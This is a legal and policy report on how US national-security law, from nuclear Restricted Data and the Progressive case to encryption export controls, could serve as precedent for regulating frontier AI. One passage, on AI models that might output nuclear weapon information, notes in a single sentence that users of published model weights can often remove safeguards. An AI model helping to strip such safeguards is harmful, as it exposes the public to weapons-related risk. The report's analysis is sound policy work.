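# Precedents for governing technology risks in the United States through national-security law

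## How a federal rule is normally justified, and what changes under national-security law

Federal agencies usually control dangerous products and activities through rules, which bind the public much as statutes do. An agency that wants to limit a pollutant or restrict a drug normally has to publish its plan, answer objections, estimate the costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. For a smaller group of technologies, the government has relied on national-security instruments, which are legal powers to control a technology for reasons of defence, intelligence or foreign policy. These powers often come with exemptions from the ordinary procedure. The government has used them on nuclear weapons information since 1946, and also on encryption, dangerous pathogens and foreign purchases of American companies. In artificial intelligence, officials have applied them since 2022 to advanced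 chips, to model weights (the learned numbers that, with a model's architecture, make up a working AI model) and to the AI company Anthropic.

A federal rule against catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could follow the ordinary process or rely on national-security law. The ordinary process is slower and more open, and the national-security cases can be understood only as departures from it.

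### An ordinary rule, step by step

A federal agency can make a rule only if a statute authorises it. If someone challenges the rule, a court decides what the statute allows. Until 2024, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also expects clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political significance. Emergency and security statutes are not automatically exempt from judicial scrutiny. In February 2026, the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, did not authorise President Trump's tariffs (Graham and Noe, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, 2026).

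Once an agency has the authority to make a rule, it drafts a proposal and estimates its effects. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that sets how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them, does not explicitly require cost-benefit analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). That requirement comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. Under the order, agencies assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule, a category that includes rules that have large economic effects, conflict with another agency's work, or raise novel legal or policy issues. If an agency expects a rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must also write a full regulatory impact analysis. The analysis estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and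 of the reasonably feasible alternatives, in numbers where possible, and the agency publishes it with the rule.

Many texts from 2023 and 2024 give the threshold as $200 million. President Biden raised it to that level in April 2023, and President Trump revoked the change on 20 January 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order 14094*). The threshold is $100 million again, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey of regulation from a free-market group. OIRA's list of pending rules dated 19 July, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), also uses that figure.

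Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on writing regulatory impact analyses, went through a similar reversal. The office issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, which it did on 12 February 2025. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still described the revision as rescinded a year later. As far as the public record shows, nothing has replaced the 2003 text since, so it still applies in December 2026, along with the $100 million threshold.

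The 2003 circular recommends discounting future effects at 3% and at 7% a year, whereas the 2023 revision used 2%. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in thirty years is worth about $552 million today at 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. Returning to the older rates therefore lowers the calculated value of preventing a distant disaster.

The draft and its analysis next go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant federal rules before agencies issue them. Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce paperwork, and President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing regulations a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), OIRA checks the rule against the President's policy, examines the impact analysis, and sends the draft to other interested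 agencies. An agency generally cannot publish the rule until OIRA approves it. The review is limited to 90 days and can be extended by up to 30, according to *Speeding Up Deregulation*, published by the legal news site JD Supra. In practice, a review takes about two and a half months. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), the group behind the survey by Crews, counted 449 rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025, 98 of them above the economic threshold.

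OIRA has roughly 58 full-time staff, which is small for this workload. In January 2025, only 6.5% of them, or about four people, were listed in its transportation and security branch, although a third of the staff had no listed branch. An executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) on 24 February 2025 extended OIRA review to the independent regulatory agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Earlier presidents had exempted these agencies.

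Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. This is the APA's notice-and-comment procedure. The agency reads the comments, revises the rule, answers significant objections in writing and sends the final version back through OIRA. Most rules then take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. An agency that can show "good cause", such as an emergency, may put an interim final rule into effect first and invite comments afterwards.

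Anyone the rule injures can usually sue. Under the APA, a court sets aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored a relevant factor or failed to explain its reasoning. Cost has become one of those factors. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a statute allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate toxic emissions from power plants where "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided to do so without considering cost. It estimated annual costs of $9.6 billion and annual direct benefits of $4 million to $6 million, plus at least $37 billion a year in benefits from incidental cuts in other pollution. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to give cost some consideration before deciding to regulate. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the agency had probably not answered an important comment.

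Graham and Noe conclude from such decisions that an agency now needs a cost-benefit analysis to defend almost any rule, unless its statute forbids one. Both men worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, and they concede that this may bias them. Most of the recent lower-court decisions they cite come from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas and Louisiana, where judges have been especially hard on agencies. Even so, the Supreme Court cases alone make it risky for an agency to issue a rule without discussing its costs.

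Congress has the last check on a new rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can disapprove the rule by a joint resolution, which the Senate can pass without the usual sixty votes to end debate. Because the President must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, disapprovals happen mostly just after the White House changes party. Of the 42 disapprovals that had become law by 4 February 2026, President Trump signed 38. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Graham and Noe point out that cost-benefit analysis has no formal part in this process. Congress can only strike down the whole rule, even where a small amendment would make it cheaper.

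The economic step of the procedure is weaker than it may look. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one input among several, alongside the statute and the administration's priorities. Private parties cannot sue to enforce Executive Order 12866 itself, so an agency that skips the analysis answers to the White House and only indirectly to a court. People also still disagree about whether the method suits every rule. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports an objection by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA's framework disregards the transfers of money that tax and benefit rules exist to make. A security official could make a similar complaint, since the method works best with effects that have a market price.

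### The ways out

The oldest exemption is in the APA itself, whose rulemaking section does not apply where a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function" of the United States. The agency can then skip notice, comments and the 30-day wait. Courts can still review the rule for arbitrariness, because the exemption covers only how the rule is made. Courts have kept the exemption fairly narrow. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to rules for civilian contractor guards at a nuclear weapons test site, and in immigration cases several courts have asked the government to show that public rulemaking would have clearly undesirable international consequences. The executive branch reads the exemption more broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign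 affairs function.

Some statutes go further than the APA exemption. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress exempted this work from the APA's rulemaking section and its chapter on judicial review. A company can still argue that an export rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute, but it cannot bring the ordinary APA claim that the rule is arbitrary. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to uphold most export decisions.

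ECRA contains a rough substitute for cost-benefit analysis. When deciding whether to control an emerging technology, regulators must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. However, the law does not require them to estimate these costs and benefits in dollars.

Section 3(d)(2) of Executive Order 12866 separately exempts rules that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function. The order still covers procurement rules and rules on the import or export of non-defence goods and services. Most of what BIS controls, including commercial chips and software, falls into the second group. A BIS rule can therefore be exempt from notice and comment but still need OIRA's review, with a full impact analysis if it crosses the $100 million threshold. Section 3(d)(2)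 does exempt rules on weapons exports, which the State Department regulates under the Arms Export Control Act.

| Type of rule | Notice and comment | OIRA review | Court review for arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significant rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military or foreign affairs rule under the APA exemption | No | No, unless it concerns procurement or non-defence trade | Yes |
| Weapons export rule under the Arms Export Control Act | No | No | Limited: courts cannot review the listing of an item as a weapon |
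| Export rule on civilian goods under ECRA | No | Yes, if significant | No |

Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one, but it exempts rules with a national-security function. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), issued by the acting head of OIRA, narrows this broad exemption to rules for which a benefit-cost analysis shows that better security is the main direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is good cause to skip notice and comment.

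Officials can also avoid rulemaking by acting against one company at a time. BIS can send an is-informed letter to privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a given transaction. Executive Order 12866 does not cover such a letter because the order applies only to statements of general applicability. The public may not learn of the letter unless the company or the government discloses it.

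### Why security rules are hard to analyse

Agencies have written full analyses for some security rules, but doing so is harder than for an ordinary health or safety rule, mainly because the benefits are so uncertain. To value a limit on a pollutant, analysts can count illnesses at different levels of exposure, but the events that security rules aim to prevent are rare, and some have never happened. If no attack of a certain kind has occurred in fifty years, the record is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual probability anywhere from close to zero to about 6%. Estimates of a rule's benefits can vary by a factor of a hundred within that range.

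Much of the relevant evidence is also secret. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to obtain a technology and how close they are, but the agency writing a rule cannot publish this in its public analysis. Commenters therefore cannot correct it, and a judge may see only a summary. This secrecy can shield a bad reason for a rule from criticism, even though it can also keep a good reason from being exposed.

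The third difficulty is that adversaries adapt. Unlike a river blocked by a flood wall, a smuggler or a foreign government looks for another route. If a control blocks 80% of attempts to buy a component, but half of the blocked buyers then find it elsewhere, the real reduction is 40%. Export lawyers discuss this problem as foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a controlled item from suppliers outside US control. If foreign availability is complete, the control has almost no benefit, but American sellers still lose the sales.

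Break-even analysis is a partial answer. The analyst does not estimate the benefit of the rule, but calculates how much the rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation where important benefits resist measurement. In its simplest form:

Net benefit per year = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C  
Break-even point: p₀ − p₁ = C ÷ L

Here p₀ is the annual probability of the harmful event without the rule, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from one event in dollars, and C is the annual cost of the rule. The result is how much the rule must reduce the probability to justify its cost. Officials with access to the secret evidence can compare that figure with their judgement of the threat. If the required reduction is larger than p₀, the rule's benefits cannot cover its cost even if it reduces the probability to zero.

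Break-even analysis does not show that the rule will achieve the required reduction. It also depends heavily on L, the assumed loss. As L rises towards a national or global catastrophe, the required reduction falls towards zero, and almost any rule passes. The method is therefore most informative where the possible loss is large but bounded and someone has seriously estimated C.

### Questions for each case

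The ordinary procedure suggests what to look for in each national-security regime, from nuclear secrecy to the recent actions on AI:

- Justification: what danger did officials name, which statute did they use, and how much of the evidence did they make public?
- Economic analysis: did anyone estimate the costs and benefits, including the chance that the technology was available elsewhere, and did OIRA review the estimate?
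- Courts: who could sue, on what grounds, and did a judge ever stop or narrow the control?
- Congress: did it authorise the control in advance, and did it later amend, limit or extend it?

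## Nuclear secrecy: Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime nuclear secrecy into a permanent legal category called Restricted Data. It covers information about nuclear weapons and related subjects, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. The government reads the law to mean that a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has produced a secret. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 Act and the 1954 Act that replaced it are the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

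### Why Congress kept wartime secrecy

Scientists started nuclear secrecy before the government took an interest. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States feared that Germany would build a uranium bomb, and some held back their papers on nuclear fission. One of these papers showed that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, ruled it out and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is good evidence that secrecy can delay an enemy, but it concerns one measurement, withheld by a small group who all agreed on the danger.

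Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded from their silence that their work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The historian David Holloway told this story in a paper quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

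The Army took over American work on the atomic bomb in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and kept even the project's existence secret. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", under the existing Espionage Act.

McMahon's committee gave up that approach within four months. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada broke in January and February 1946. Secretary of War Robert Patterson testified that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover information that private people discovered for themselves. The committee also found it hard to separate science from engineering. It replaced the two types of information with a single category, Restricted Data. Members of the House proposed the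 death penalty for some disclosures and five more years of military control. The bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by nine votes and became law on 1 August 1946.

Congress openly stated the danger that other countries would build the bomb, but it did not expect secrecy to prevent this for long. In its report, the Senate committee described the secrets as facts of nature that other nations "can and will discover", and warned that the protection secrecy provided was growing weaker by the day. Secrecy would delay other countries, but the committee did not estimate by how long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

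By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, but only contractors of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, could see the necessary data. President Eisenhower told Congress in February 1954 that the restrictions dated from a time when the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, which it had since lost. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies see Restricted Data in specific fields if they followed the AEC's security rules. The Act left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, so companies gained access to the data but no general right to publish it.

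### How the control works

The 1954 definition is still in force. It covers "all data" on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Data that meets the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data is secret by default, unless the government has declassified it or moved it to another category. Under ordinary classification, information stays open until an official decides to classify it.

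| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Atomic Energy Act |
| What makes information secret | An authorised official decides that it qualifies | It falls within the statutory definition |
| Information from private research | Generally outside the system | Within the definition |
| Release | Can happen automatically on a set date | Requires a decision to declassify |

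To receive Restricted Data from the government, a person needs a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. The Department of Energy, which inherited this part of the AEC's work, declassifies by subject. A senior official first decides that the government can publish a type of information "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Reviewers then apply that decision to individual documents, which may number in the thousands. In August 1948, for example, the AEC opened up mathematics, instruments and most research in the physical and biological sciences, but kept control of fission, weapons and the heaviest elements, which effectively ruled out open work on reactors.

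The 1954 Act also let officials move information about the military use of weapons into a category now called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the category's name, the information in it is still classified, but the Defense Department can protect it much as it protects other military secrets.

Under the Energy Department's current regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Part 1045, 2018), new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's director of classification decides whether to classify it. The director considers how widely known the information already is, whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, and whether publication would benefit the public, including through economic growth. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.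 Detailed weapon designs are presumed to be secret, while basic science and most information on civilian reactors are presumed to be open.

Part 1045 also softens the rule that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, although it need not reveal any details. This process is hard to reconcile with the statute's automatic secrecy. In practice, it gives private researchers a safeguard similar to the official act that ordinary classification requires, but the department can change the safeguard because it exists only in a regulation.

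The Act backs the secrecy with criminal penalties. As the law stood in 1979, a person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for life. Someone who only had "reason to believe" the disclosure would have that effect faced up to ten years. Possessing Restricted Data was not in itself a crime, and private researchers who had never had access to government secrets did not have to submit their work for review before publication. But anyone who made an invention useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to report it or apply for a patent. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to block a disclosure before it happened.

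### Doubts about private research

Although the Act defined Restricted Data to include "all data" on certain subjects, government lawyers were not certain that it gave them power over private research. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC that Congress had probably meant to cover such work, but that an amendment could remove the doubt. The AEC forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing. The question hardly mattered for the next decade, because everyone who worked with Restricted Data did so under an AEC contract or permit.

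In 1960 several companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission worried that centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material in small, easily hidden plants. In 1961 it extended its permit rules to companies doing centrifuge research, even if they wanted no government data. It then drafted a regulation, Part 26, stating openly that privately generated information could be Restricted Data and that its creator needed a permit to share it.

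The draft first met resistance inside the government. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, thought that if Congress had wanted to take such a drastic step, it would have said so specifically. Franklin Parks, the AEC's legal expert, saw "substantial merit" in these arguments, but replied that Congress had written the Act when the public was intensely concerned about the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version that did not mention criminal penalties.

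The AEC published the proposal for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association objected that the Act gave little support for controlling private data and that the rule violated the constitutional protections of free speech and due process. A revised version later that year did not satisfy the critics. When the AEC tried to answer the complaint that the rule's terms were too vague, its staff objected that precise definitions would leave loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners referred the legal questions for another study. They never issued Part 26, partly because of the public comments, and no court considered it. The AEC went back to negotiating contracts that bound companies to secrecy without paying them.

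### What secrecy cost

People in science and industry complained about the effects of secrecy throughout the 1950s. James Beckerley, the AEC's director of classification, made an early argument from foreign availability when he told Congress in 1953 that withholding reactor data was pointless if other countries had published it. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, testified in 1957 that classified reactor research had produced few patentable ideas and that secrecy caused American inventors to lose their foreign patent rights. In the same hearings, the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon said that universities could not teach advanced students properly, and that researchers dared not publish original ideas because they could not tell what the AEC had declassified.

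The AEC disagreed. Its general manager, Kenneth Fields, had said in 1956 that classification had not interfered with the peaceful development of atomic energy. Neither side offered a dollar estimate, and neither did the House Committee on Government Operations when it collected these arguments in 1980. The closest thing to one in the committee's account of Restricted Data is the record of a board that compensates inventors under the Act. The board had considered 40 applications by 1980, and one claim that partly concerned a secrecy order ended in a $120,000 settlement. Such payments provide little information about research that people abandoned or never started.

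Later rulemaking did not supply the missing estimate. The Department of Energy proposed the first version of Part 1045 in 1997, with a comment period and a public hearing. When it revised the rule in 2018, it again sought public comment and received one relevant comment, which corrected a deadline for appeals. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department's statement accompanying the final rule, reports that the White House budget office did not consider the rule "significant", so it needed no full impact analysis. The department also certified that the rule would have no significant economic impact on a substantial number of small organisations, because very few private bodies have access to Restricted Data. The statement's discussion of these reviews gives no dollar figure for the cost of secrecy to science or industry.

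The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, called the 2018 rule a "major rule" in its report, *Department of Energy*. A major rule normally has an economic effect large enough to make it significant as well, so one of the two classifications is probably a mistake. Either way, an analysis of the 2018 changes would have measured only the effect of revising the procedure. The larger costs come from the statute, which Congress passed long before agencies had to write regulatory impact analyses. The government may have made an unpublished or classified estimate of those costs, but none appears in the hearings that the House committee reviewed or in the 2018 statement.

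Part 1045 may now need regular renewal. In *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), the Department of Energy announced that certain regulations would expire unless officials extended them, for no more than five years at a time. The list includes Part 1045 and Part 1016, which covers companies with access permits. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant adverse comments led the department to withdraw it. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act's definition and penalties would remain, but private researchers would lose the safeguard of a written decision by the Secretary.

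### The Progressive case

The government tested its power over private information in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read published material and questioned government scientists, and the government did not claim that he had seen classified documents. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

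On 27 February the Department of Energy received a copy of the article, with a request to check its technical accuracy. The department's reviewers concluded that parts of it were Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine decided to publish the whole article. The Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order on 9 March. After a closed hearing, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive*.

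An injunction of this kind is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck one down but suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from revealing troop movements in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to block publication of a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Byron White pointed out that Congress had not authorised such an order.

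The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act provided the missing authority. The Act made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, and allowed courts to block such disclosures in advance. The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that the article also contained unpublished concepts and that the danger came from bringing the concepts together.

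The magazine replied that any diligent researcher could find the same information, and that other countries had it or could get it. It also challenged the statute, which prohibits communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but does not specifically mention publication. The magazine argued that the Act's definition of Restricted Data was so broad that it banned protected speech, and so vague that citizens could not know what the government had declassified.

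Warren sided with the government on each point. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and added that selecting and combining the public facts took skill. He held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad, and that "communicate" included publishing in a magazine. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of bomb construction to debate nuclear policy.

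The harder question was whether the danger justified a prior restraint. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He compared publication to revealing troop movements, since a nuclear war could begin without warning. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could kill people on an enormous scale, and that most judges would put the right to life ahead of freedom of the press.

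Because the loss from nuclear war would be nearly unlimited, even a tiny increase in its probability would seem to justify the order, as in a break-even calculation. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan had proposed a stricter test, requiring the government to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause such a disaster. An article that might speed up another country's weapons programme by some unknown amount would probably fail that test. The public also could not check Warren's finding about what was new, because much of the evidence was secret.

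No higher court decided whether he was right. *The Progressive* appealed, and the Supreme Court refused to order a faster hearing, partly because of the magazine's delays. On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter with substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The federal appeals court heard arguments in the main case on 13 September, and two days later the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley. On 16 September another Wisconsin paper, *The Madison Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter. The next day the Justice Department gave up its attempt to stop publication and asked the courts to dismiss both cases.

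The dismissal meant that no higher court reviewed the injunction, a preliminary decision by one trial judge that binds no other court. In a settlement a year later, the government released about 95% of the secret court record, and Warren announced that the government would prosecute no one. The defendants had to pay their own legal expenses of about $250,000.

The lawsuit may also have helped spread the secret. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown stated in a public affidavit that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. The affidavit gave foreign readers official confirmation that the published material was sound. Part 1045 now forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in open publications.

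### How Congress watched over it

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, oversaw the AEC and heard most of the complaints about secrecy in the 1950s. A panel that reported to the committee in 1956 recommended keeping automatic secrecy at creation only for information about nuclear weapons. Congress had also considered a House proposal to release Restricted Data after three years unless officials found a continuing need for secrecy. Neither proposal became law. The AEC relaxed many restrictions by declassifying subjects, but the Joint Committee did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

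Congress had abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, so the House Committee on Government Operations investigated after the Progressive case. It published its findings in December 1980, in a report that also covered cryptography. The report included an essay by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's historian, on the idea that information could be "born classified". Hewlett found that the AEC had relied on this idea throughout its existence but had almost never used the phrase. He also reconstructed the failure of Part 26 from the agency's files.

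The Energy Department told the committee that the Act had been an effective legal tool, because courts had enforced it even though the information became public. Representative Paul McCloskey challenged this at a hearing, asking the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law mattered more than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". McCloskey, a former prosecutor, also doubted that a jury would convict a private citizen who had published such material.

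The committee postponed judgement because it had not yet received the newly released court documents. McCloskey introduced a bill that would have required proof that a private citizen specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. It would also have excluded lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The current definition contains no such exception.

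When Congress did amend these provisions, it strengthened the government's control. In 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked for the power to return Formerly Restricted Data to the stricter Restricted Data category. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, he wrote that the data included sensitive design information that needed better protection. The request became part of the defence bill for the 2013 financial year, and the resulting power is now in Part 1045. The Defense Department must agree to each transfer.

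The immediate effect on the public was small, because both categories were already secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* described a possible benefit for openness. If officials moved the most sensitive material back into Restricted Data, they could declassify the least sensitive, treat the rest as ordinary secrets and abolish the category in between.

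### Whether the Act already covers AI

The definition does not depend on how someone produces the data, so the Act may already apply to some AI outputs. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data. The model's use of public sources would not necessarily protect the developer, because Morland had also combined public sources. This claim about existing nuclear law is narrower than proposals to classify AI research itself the way nuclear research is classified.

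In their view, the result depends partly on who controls the model weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter what the model tells users, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If a company publishes the weights, users can often remove such safeguards. If the weights contain a weapon design that users can extract, they might themselves be Restricted Data from the moment training put the design there. The government could ask a court to block their release, but could not recover them afterwards.

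A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had at least reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings could help prove this. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were getting closer to posing real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. But a general warning about future models is weak evidence about a particular answer from a particular model. It would also be perverse if keeping quiet about risks made companies safer from prosecution.

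Zhang and Henderson's conclusion that a court would very probably hold a model liable for such outputs looks too confident, because it relies heavily on the Progressive case, which they acknowledge is not binding. The Energy Department's own regulation also requires a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary before the department classifies privately generated information. Much of what a model can explain about nuclear physics and civilian reactors is presumed to be open.

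Developers cannot easily test whether a model reveals Restricted Data without knowing what that data is, and people who do know are not allowed to confirm it outside authorised channels. Large AI companies may be able to arrange private tests with the government. For smaller companies, Zhang and Henderson recommend clear thresholds and a standard way to request an evaluation.

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may displace state rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of certain large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Under the doctrine of field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for federal law. Zhang and Henderson suggest that nuclear information may be such a subject, since the Act has no clause that preserves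 state power.

Congress left the states some room in nuclear matters. Section 274(k) of the Atomic Energy Act provides that nothing in that section limits state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, though the clause does not mention Restricted Data. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also held that federal nuclear law did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law after a plutonium contamination. A state law that made developers pay for deaths resulting from the disclosure of bomb designs would have a better chance of surviving than a ban on disclosing them, which would be vulnerable to federal preemption. State rules on biological or cyber risks would be unaffected in either case because the Act does not cover those risks.

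Zhang and Henderson finally question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest putting more effort into controlling the later steps toward a weapon. Even a correct bomb design is of little use to someone who cannot obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already targets a later step, using inspections to stop countries from diverting nuclear material into weapons.

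## Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, most advanced American work on it took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. The government controlled encryption mainly through export law. It put encryption on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment that nobody may export without a State Department licence. Congress never made encryption secret from the moment of its invention, as it did with nuclear weapon designs, and Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But software companies preferred to sell one version everywhere, so export limits often weakened what they sold to Americans too.

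### The dispute over academic research

In the mid-1970s university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA gave two reasons for worrying about such work, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. Foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and replace them, which would deprive the United States of intelligence. Researchers might also publish methods similar to those in American government codes, which could help others break them. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that codes stay in use for decades. The NSA was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030, while some of its older machines dated from shortly after the Second World War.

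In 1980 Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made a rough comparison of what the United States would gain and lose by restricting encryption. He wrote that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and the historian David Kahn had estimated that the NSA could read just 4% of the traffic it intercepted. The United States was also the world's most computerised nation, so it had the most to lose from weak encryption. However, Hellman had no access to the secret evidence, and even 4% of the traffic could include very valuable messages.

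The NSA had little formal power over private researchers, and some of its early efforts exceeded its legal authority. In April 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had already checked and learned that no such directive covered research. The House committee later found no law, policy or regulation behind the claim, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were classified from the moment of creation.

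Later that year Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting certain papers at a forthcoming symposium might violate the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The institute held the symposium anyway, and some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

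Patent law gave the government a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. The penalty for disclosure was a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. After protests, the government lifted the order in June, and in October it lifted a second order, on a cheap voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle planned to sell. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print.

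Officials also relied on persuasion. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee about three articles that went unpublished because the NSA intervened. One was Deavours's own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved a German cipher machine before the Second World War. The committee urged the agency to stop asking authors to withhold papers for reasons it said it could not disclose.

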